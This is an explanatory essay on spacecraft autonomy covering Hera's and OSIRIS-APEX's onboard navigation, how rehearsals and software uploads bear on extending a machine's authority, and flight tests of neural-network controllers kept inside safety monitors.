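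Hera was 25 to 30 kilometres from its two target asteroids when their early characterisation began, according to ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*. By the end of November, ESA had decided to use autonomous navigation from the start of asteroid operations rather than only near the end of the mission. Hera then changed course without ground supervision, which ESA describes as a first for any European deep-space mission.

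The communications delay is a weak reason for Hera to need autonomy at 25 kilometres, although GMV gives it as the reason. GMV has an interest in presenting the decision as a sign of confidence in its product. A signal took about 21.5 minutes to travel to Hera and back in late November, and at 12 centimetres per second Hera moves only about 155 metres in that time. The work on the ground takes far longer, and ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026) says that preparing a set of commands may take ten hours.

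| Distance | Time to cover it at 12 cm/s |
|---|---|
| 25 km | 58 hours |
| 5 km | 12 hours |
| 1 km | 2.3 hours |

If the software sent Hera straight towards an asteroid from 25 kilometres away, people would have more than two days to notice and send a correction. From 1 kilometre, Hera would arrive long before they could prepare one. Starting early is therefore more cautious than the original plan, under which full autonomy would have been switched on for the first time in the experimental phase, when people could help least.

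Weeks of success at 25 kilometres, however, will provide little evidence about tracking boulders on a tumbling Dimorphos, because Hera uses the outline of Didymos at that distance. ESA should treat the change to feature tracking as a separate extension of authority, with its own criteria.

People also still do much of the work. ESA's flight dynamics team has about ten people on each shift, and six teams examine Hera's data and check one another's results. They estimate the asteroids' orbits, masses and rotation. GMV says the onboard system carries out a flight plan that people define, and that its autonomy increases until Hera calculates its own manoeuvres and escape burns.

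### When Hera should break off

Hera's software compares readings from its sensors, stops using a sensor that appears faulty, and switches to other equipment if it can. In an extreme emergency it can order a collision avoidance manoeuvre, according to ESA's *Fault detection isolation and recovery*. It may also order the manoeuvre based on its own estimate of the collision risk.

Califano, whose advisers included the ESA engineer Jesús Gil Fernández, studied how such a test could work during a very close flyby. The monitor runs separately from the main guidance loop. In two of the three designs, it predicts the range of possible distances at closest approach and compares them with a keep-out sphere around the asteroids. If the predicted closest distance is *d*, its standard deviation is *σ* and the sphere's radius is *R*, a simple version of the risk is

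$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R-d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the prediction is 1,000 metres and the radius is 500. With a standard deviation of 150 metres, the chance of entering the sphere is about 0.04 per cent. With 300 metres it is almost 5 per cent, so a monitor with a 1 per cent threshold would abort even though the predicted path had not changed. The thesis explores possible designs and does not set Hera's flight rules.

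GMV reports that Hera has found hundreds of previously unknown boulders circling the two asteroids. If some of them travel outside the sphere that sets a spacecraft's distance limit, the spacecraft could obey the limit and still hit one. ESA has a good reason to measure the boulders' paths from a distance before it allows the closest flybys, and it may have to redraw the limits.

ESA also plans to use Hera to test other people's software in August 2027, after the main mission. According to ESA (2026), one processor core will fly the spacecraft while guest programs run on the other for two or three hours at a time. Controllers will shut a program off immediately if it causes problems. The mission manager, Ian Carnelli, says the goal is "not to hand over control of Hera". This arrangement lets a team compare what new software would have done with what the spacecraft did, before giving the software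 any authority.

### More autonomy at Apophis

NASA is sending OSIRIS-REx, renamed OSIRIS-APEX, to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass very close to Earth in April 2029. In *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis*, Moreau, Adam and colleagues (2025) explain why the team wants the spacecraft to do more on its own there.

At Bennu, the navigators worked in a 24-hour cycle of downloading images, calculating the spacecraft's path and sending the result back. This took two shifts a day, often six days a week. The spacecraft could not receive an update based on new images until about 48 hours after a manoeuvre. The budget for the Apophis encounter is about two-thirds of what the same work cost at Bennu.

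Apophis also rotates more slowly, about once every 30 hours compared with every 4.3 hours for Bennu. The spacecraft could photograph all of Bennu in one five-hour session, but at Apophis it will need short sessions every few hours, so its position estimate must be precise nearly all the time. The team wants the landmark-matching software from the Bennu descent to update that estimate every two or three hours. The software's onboard models are cruder than those on the ground, but a calculation from recent images can be more accurate than a careful one that is three days old.

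The team simulated a mapping phase that has to cover 70 per cent of the asteroid. With onboard updates the spacecraft covered 82 per cent, and with two ground updates a week it covered 42 per cent.

This would widen the software's authority a lot. At Bennu it corrected two burns and predicted one contact during a four-hour descent, whereas at Apophis it would help aim the spacecraft for months. It would also have to work up to 15 kilometres away, not just within 1 kilometre, by treating the whole asteroid as a single landmark. Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that safety will be harder to analyse in advance, because the team will no longer know exactly where the spacecraft will point. They plan to change the fault protection and keep a path calculated on the ground, updated weekly, as a backup.

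People would still design the manoeuvres. To make these easier to check, the team is considering having the spacecraft hold one of a few approved orientations and fire three sets of thrusters in turn. Only the length of each firing would change. The burns would be slightly less accurate, but people could establish beforehand that none of the approved orientations would expose the instruments to the Sun.

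The team also hopes to simplify what happens after a fault. At Bennu, entering safe mode could have changed the spacecraft's speed by 1 or 2 centimetres per second. In the worst direction, that was enough to cause a collision within 12 hours, and people might have needed 24 hours to find out. The spacecraft was therefore programmed to burn towards the Sun and drift away whenever it entered safe mode, and planners had to prepare a route back for every phase of the mission.

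### Does success prove too much?

Moreau and colleagues support that simplification partly by noting that the spacecraft had entered safe mode only once since its launch in 2016. One event in almost nine years is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of one every 22 months. Their estimate that a dangerous safe-mode entry had less than a 1 per cent chance of happening during the whole Bennu campaign is a better argument, because it also accounts for the direction of the push.

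Critics of staged testing could point to many cases like this, where each success makes people more willing to extend the machine's authority even when it adds little evidence. If two clean rehearsals are treated simply as two independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A good rehearsal provides more evidence than a count of successes, however. ATV's measured angle was a fifteenth of its limit, which is far more informative than knowing only that it passed. Comparing hundreds of measurements with a simulation's predictions can also show whether thousands of simulated runs can be trusted, but only for conditions that the rehearsal shares with the real event.

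Suppose a team is 90 per cent sure that its guidance is sound, and flawed guidance would pass a rehearsal half the time. One success should raise the team's confidence to about 95 per cent, and a second under different conditions should raise it to about 97 per cent. If the second rehearsal repeats the first, a flaw that stayed hidden once will probably stay hidden again, so confidence should remain near 95 per cent. Success in an easy rehearsal that flawed guidance would pass 95 per cent of the time should barely raise confidence.

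The Mars test illustrates the danger. In March 2025 GMV's engineer said that performance was not the test's main goal. In November 2026, with no further planetary flyby in between, the company wrote that the tests on Earth and Mars had "demonstrated the system’s reliability". The 50 days of tests on the replica are a stronger reason for confidence, and the Earth test is more relevant than the Mars test to navigation at 25 kilometres.

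A team can protect itself by writing down, before each rehearsal, which results would stop the next step and which conditions the rehearsal does not cover. If no plausible result would change the decision, the rehearsal only gives the operators practice. ATV's controllers, for example, worked from limits that the three control centres had agreed beforehand.

### Which uploads reopen the tests

How many earlier tests an upload reopens depends on whether it can alter which action the spacecraft takes, when it takes it, or whether it can still escape. A team could sort its uploads along these lines:

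| Upload | What to repeat before using it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A value within a range already tested | The planned sequence, on the replica | A new camera exposure time |
| A value outside that range, or any change to a filter's gain | Closed-loop simulations, including injected faults | The gain that the 2005 project lowered |
| A new map or set of landmarks | Matching tests on real images, then simulations of the whole descent | Bennu's landmark catalogue |
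| Existing software in a new role | Closed-loop tests and a new analysis of how it could fail | Landmark matching that aims instruments at Apophis |
| A new limit, monitor or escape burn | Every test of the abort, followed by the approval that the original limit required | Bennu's hazard map |
| A complete new flight program | The full set of pre-launch tests | Hera's upload of July 2026 |

Engineers under time pressure will be tempted to put a change in the first row when it belongs in the second, so someone outside the group that wants the change should choose the row. If an upload widens the spacecraft's authority, the people who approved the original boundary should also approve the new one, even if the software passes every test.

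The team also needs to test the return to earlier software. Hera's controllers restarted its two processing streams one at a time, which let them look for a bad load on the first before relying on it in the second. But restoring old software helps only if it suits the spacecraft's new situation. A version that can navigate by the outline of Didymos from 25 kilometres may be useless 1 kilometre from Dimorphos, so before each closer approach the team has to check that the fallback version can fly the spacecraft away from there.

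## Putting trained neural networks inside the limits

Engineers could read every line of the flight program that Hera received in July 2026. Reading a neural network tells them much less, because it is a chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that a computer sets during training. In reinforcement learning, a program controls a simulated spacecraft, receives a score for each action, and adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. People still choose the objective and the limits, but they express the objective as a score, and training produces the decision rule.

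### A rule that nobody wrote

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite launched in January 2025, has flown with both kinds of controller. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe its ordinary controller, which turns the satellite with three reaction wheels. In simplified form, its rule for the turning force is

$$\tau = -k_p\,e - k_d\,\omega$$

where *e* is the pointing error, *ω* is the turning rate, and *k*<sub>p</sub> and *k*<sub>d</sub> are gains that engineers tuned by hand. A reviewer can see at once that the wheels push against the error, and that they stop pushing when the satellite is on target and still.

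The network that replaced this controller during tests takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, turning rate and wheel speeds at two successive seconds, and outputs three wheel commands. Judging by its layout, it stores about 11,000 numbers, none of which corresponds to a limit or a gain. Testing every combination of ten values for each input would take 10<sup>39</sup> runs.

A trained network is usually fixed in flight and gives the same output for the same input, as Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2026 framework. Engineers can therefore freeze it like other software and replay its decisions exactly. But a replay doesn't show what the network will do with an input nobody has tried. Retraining can change all 11,000 numbers in the network at once, so engineers cannot trace the change to one rule and repeat only the tests that depend on it. They should treat a retrained network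 as a new controller and count clean runs from zero.

The score needs as much review as any other objective. The Würzburg researchers who developed InnoCube's network rewarded it for reducing the pointing error, with a bonus for coming within about 1 degree, and deducted points for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. They also penalised abrupt changes in the commands so that the network would not learn to score well through jerky control. Despite the speed penalty, the network could still exceed 10 degrees per second if better pointing earned more points than it lost for speed. Separate software set the hard limit and would shut the controller down if the spacecraft turned faster than 20 degrees per second.

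Training with a sensible score can still produce a poor network, so a reviewer cannot judge a network only by its layout and the score used in training. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) used the same score and layout to train several networks for Astrobee, a 30-centimetre robot that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. A network that faced widely varied goals from the start reached its goal in fewer than 10 per cent of simulated trials. Another, which started with an easy half-metre move and progressed through 22 levels of difficulty, succeeded in about 92 per cent.

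Networks also tend to perform well within the range of cases they trained on and badly outside it. Engineers therefore vary the simulation during training. The Würzburg team, for example, changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent either way and added sensor noise. This prepares a network for the kinds of error that engineers thought to include, but not necessarily for others.

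### Why proofs cover only small problems

A formal proof about a network can start with a range of positions and speeds instead of a single case. The computer calculates every command the network could issue within that range, then everywhere the spacecraft could be one step later. For the proof to be valid, each calculated range must include every real possibility, so it usually includes some impossible ones too. The next step starts from this inflated range.

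If each one-second step inflated the range by 10 per cent, an uncertainty of 1 centimetre would grow to about 3 metres in a minute. Near a docking port, the proof would fail even if the real craft were safe. Engineers can divide the starting range into smaller pieces, but each additional input multiplies the number of pieces. Current methods therefore work only for small problems and short periods.

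*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* distinguishes proofs about a network from proofs about the whole spacecraft. Engineers might prove that a docking network never commands forward thrust when its distance input is below 5 metres. Whether the craft stays 5 metres away also depends on its rangefinder, thrusters and existing speed.

### Networks that have flown

That review, from November 2026, covers 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to spacecraft. Only three report tests in orbit. Two of these describe the same Astrobee flight, and the third is the InnoCube paper. The count does not include the Aerospace Corporation's small satellite, which Hobbs and colleagues describe. The corporation is an American research organisation. The largest group, 131 papers, used simplified or unspecified simulations or fitted none of the other categories.

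| | Aerospace satellite | InnoCube | Astrobee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network controlled | Which way to point | Reaction wheels | Force and turning force |
| Response to unsafe behaviour | Safety guardrail | Switch off the controller and idle | Conventional controller holds position |
| Did the response act in flight? | Results left for a later paper | No | Yes, once |

The Aerospace network chose pointing directions for a satellite about the size of a shoebox. A sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. In processor tests, the team found two errors, one in how often the network issued commands and one in how it calculated them, and corrected both before the flight.

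In orbit, the Sun drifted towards the assigned direction and the network turned the sensor away. The sensor stayed within the Sun limit throughout, but after about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement. This may have been unavoidable. If the Sun is *s* degrees from the assigned direction, a sensor that stays at least 45 degrees from the Sun must point at least 45 − *s* degrees away from the assigned direction. Once *s* falls below 15, no controller can meet both requirements, and giving up the pointing requirement is the right choice.

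The engineers also built a watchdog, a program that predicts whether the network is about to perform badly. It uses intermediate values inside the network, which the engineers had related to the chance of meeting both requirements through simulations. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, about 350 seconds before the satellite missed the pointing requirement. A separate score showed that conditions still resembled the simulations.

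The result is promising, but one event is not enough to estimate how often the watchdog would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The Sun's path is also easy to predict, so an ordinary calculation of *s* might have given the same warning. A fault that the simulations did not include would be a harder test.

The trial is weak evidence of how a network would perform in a landing or docking, because this one controlled only the satellite's pointing. A bad command could have blinded a sensor or reduced the satellite's power, but it could not have caused a collision. Hobbs and colleagues also left the safety guardrail results for later, so the trial does not yet show whether a monitor could safely take over from the network.

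### InnoCube's wheels and its Safety Cage

On InnoCube, the network drove the wheels directly. The Würzburg researchers trained it entirely in simulation and first used it to turn the satellite on 30 October 2025. After retraining it for tighter safety limits, they tested it on seven manoeuvres on 17 December, six of them the same turn. Each time, it brought all three axes within 1 degree of the target and held them there for at least 15 seconds.

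The ordinary controller managed this in three of seven attempts, but its designers had never tuned it for such accuracy because the mission's strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present the comparison only as context.

The better evidence is that the network still reached its target despite faults nobody had simulated. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting up, and wheels sometimes stopped responding near zero speed. The network took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in the seven manoeuvres, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. The delay did no harm to a satellite that was only turning, but a cargo ship closing on a station at 7 centimetres per second would travel about 4 metres in an extra minute.

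The reported accuracy also depends on how well InnoCube estimated its own orientation. During the tests, it did this by adding up gyroscope readings, with no outside reference. A leftover gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second would turn the satellite 2.4 degrees off target in two minutes without appearing in the results. The tests show that the network can do the controller's job of driving the estimated error to nearly zero, but they don't show where the satellite was actually pointing.

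A separate program called the Safety Cage watched the tests. If the satellite broke a limit, it would switch off the controller and send no more commands. The limit on wheel speed shows how such a program can restrain a network without examining it. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way, at a rate that depends only on how hard each is to turn. For a satellite that starts at rest, a wheel speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute gives

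$$\omega = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{satellite}}}\,\Omega = \frac{5.68\times10^{-5}}{4.28\times10^{-2}}\times 1{,}500 \approx 2\ \text{revolutions per minute}$$

or 12 degrees per second. At the wheel's full speed of 16,400 revolutions per minute, it would be about 130. The bound holds whatever the network commands. About its long axis the satellite turns more easily, and even with that wheel limited to 700 revolutions per minute it could reach about 24 degrees per second, so the direct check on turning rate was still necessary.

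The cage never had to act, so the flight gives no evidence about how well it would have worked. It also had an easy fallback. InnoCube can safely do nothing because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power while it tumbles.

### A docking attempt that failed safely

Astrobee's flight came closest to a terminal operation. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced the robot's standard controller with the network that had succeeded in 92 per cent of simulated trials. Their paper, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (2025), reports that the robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes on 27 May 2025.

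During the first attempt to dock, the position error exceeded a set threshold. The software broke off the approach by itself and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then decided to start a second attempt, which succeeded even though the radio link dropped out. Crewed stations divide authority between machine and person in the same way.

The researchers could not determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect a problem with the robot's estimate of its position. The standard controller used the same estimate to hold the robot still. The estimate was accurate enough for that, but a larger error could have caused both the network and its backup to fail, as guidance and collision avoidance both did in the 2005 collision.

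The standard for success was also loose. In the simulations, a trial counted as a success if the robot ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal, and the network still failed about 8 per cent of the time. Such errors and failures are acceptable for a small robot pushed by fans, but not for a 20-tonne cargo ship. Chapin and colleagues say that spacecraft will need safety guarantees that engineers can verify.

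### A plan that people can check first

People can also use a trained model on the ground and send the spacecraft only what they have checked. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and to lay out a path as a series of waypoints.

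JPL's engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that they reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images the model had used, so the engineers divided the route there more finely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing the changes as minor, but the example shows that the review was useful because the engineers had information the model lacked.

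The model has far more stored numbers than InnoCube's network, and the engineers could not read its reasoning from them. They did not need to, because its output was a list of waypoints and commands that they could inspect and simulate without time pressure. During the drive, the rover's existing navigation software could still steer around obstacles between waypoints.

A landing team could use a model the same way, for example to draft a hazard map or propose an approach path, and then put the result through the usual tests. But the team could not review a network's thruster commands in the last seconds of descent, when only onboard software can check each command before the thrusters fire.

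### How far a monitor can bound a network

The case for flying an unverified network is that engineers can put a simple, verified monitor around it. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes such a monitor for small satellites, tested only in simulation. The monitor checks every proposed action against six rules, one of which blocks any manoeuvre that would raise the chance of collision to 1 in 10,000 or more. The work of checking grows with the number of rules, not the size of the network. If this is right, engineers could replace a small network with a much larger one without complicating the monitor.

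The objection is that a monitor protects only against hazards it can detect in time to escape. Glass Box's collision rule relies on the spacecraft's own estimate of its orbit. Glass Box also cancels bad commands or replaces them with a safe default, which suits a satellite with nothing nearby. But a lander would fall if a bad braking command were cancelled and not replaced with a better one. Another rule suspends the network when the battery drops below 20 per cent, which during a descent would remove the controller when the lander most needed one.

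The argument weakens further when the network and its monitor share data. Suppose a network starts a dangerous approach in 2 per cent of attempts, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the danger, the craft collides about once in 5,000 attempts. But if a quarter of the dangerous approaches come from bad navigation data that the monitor also uses, it may miss all of them, which would raise the rate to about one in 194. A separate rangefinder might remove that risk, but a better network would not.

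The safety a monitor can guarantee depends mostly on the backup. In docking and touch-and-go sampling, the backup only has to move the craft away, and engineers can test that manoeuvre thoroughly. An impactor has no safe retreat, but a monitor can at least reject a target that is far from its predicted position.

Landing is the hardest case. Near the ground, the backup has to be able to finish the landing, so the team needs a verified conventional landing controller anyway. The network must therefore offer something more, such as lower fuel use or the ability to adapt to a fault. The review describes simulated Mars landings in which a network adapted to random engine failures. But an engine failure, when the network would be most valuable, may also leave the conventional backup unable to land, and the monitor would then have nothing safe to switch to.

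The argument for a monitor is therefore strong when a docking or sampling craft has independent sensing and a tested escape maneuver. It is much weaker for the last part of a landing, where engineers would need evidence that the network itself is reliable.

### Evidence before a network flies an approach

None of the three flights tested taking control away from a network while the craft was moving fast near something it could damage. A team that wants to fly a network in those conditions should force takeovers in simulation, at random moments and at the worst ones it can find, and follow each through to a safe state. The network has to be flying the craft in these tests because it may reach combinations of speed and tilt that the conventional controller never would, and an escape burn designed for ordinary approaches might not work from there.

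The team also needs to find out where the network stops working. The team can push the simulation beyond the training conditions, with slower thrusters, longer measurement delays and more unusual lighting, until the network fails. The limit on the network's authority should then lie well inside the range of conditions where it works, and should be defined by quantities that sensors can measure. For example, the network might keep control only while the closing speed is below 10 centimetres per second and two independent range readings agree.

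A cheap next step would be to fly a network without letting it control the spacecraft. It could run beside the conventional controller during another mission's docking, as guest programs are to do on Hera, and engineers could check its commands for anything strange. But they would not see where those commands would have taken the craft, because every new measurement would come from the path the conventional controller was flying. The network would eventually have to steer, first at a distance from which the craft would drift clear if its thrusters stopped, while the conventional controller still handled the final approach.

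At each stage, the team should run the neural network and the conventional controller through the same simulated cases, with the same faults and sensors. InnoCube's engineers could not tell from their comparison which kind was better, because they had tuned only one of them for the task. If a well-tuned conventional controller docks as reliably as the neural network and uses no more fuel, the team should fly the conventional one, because its engineers can understand how it works.
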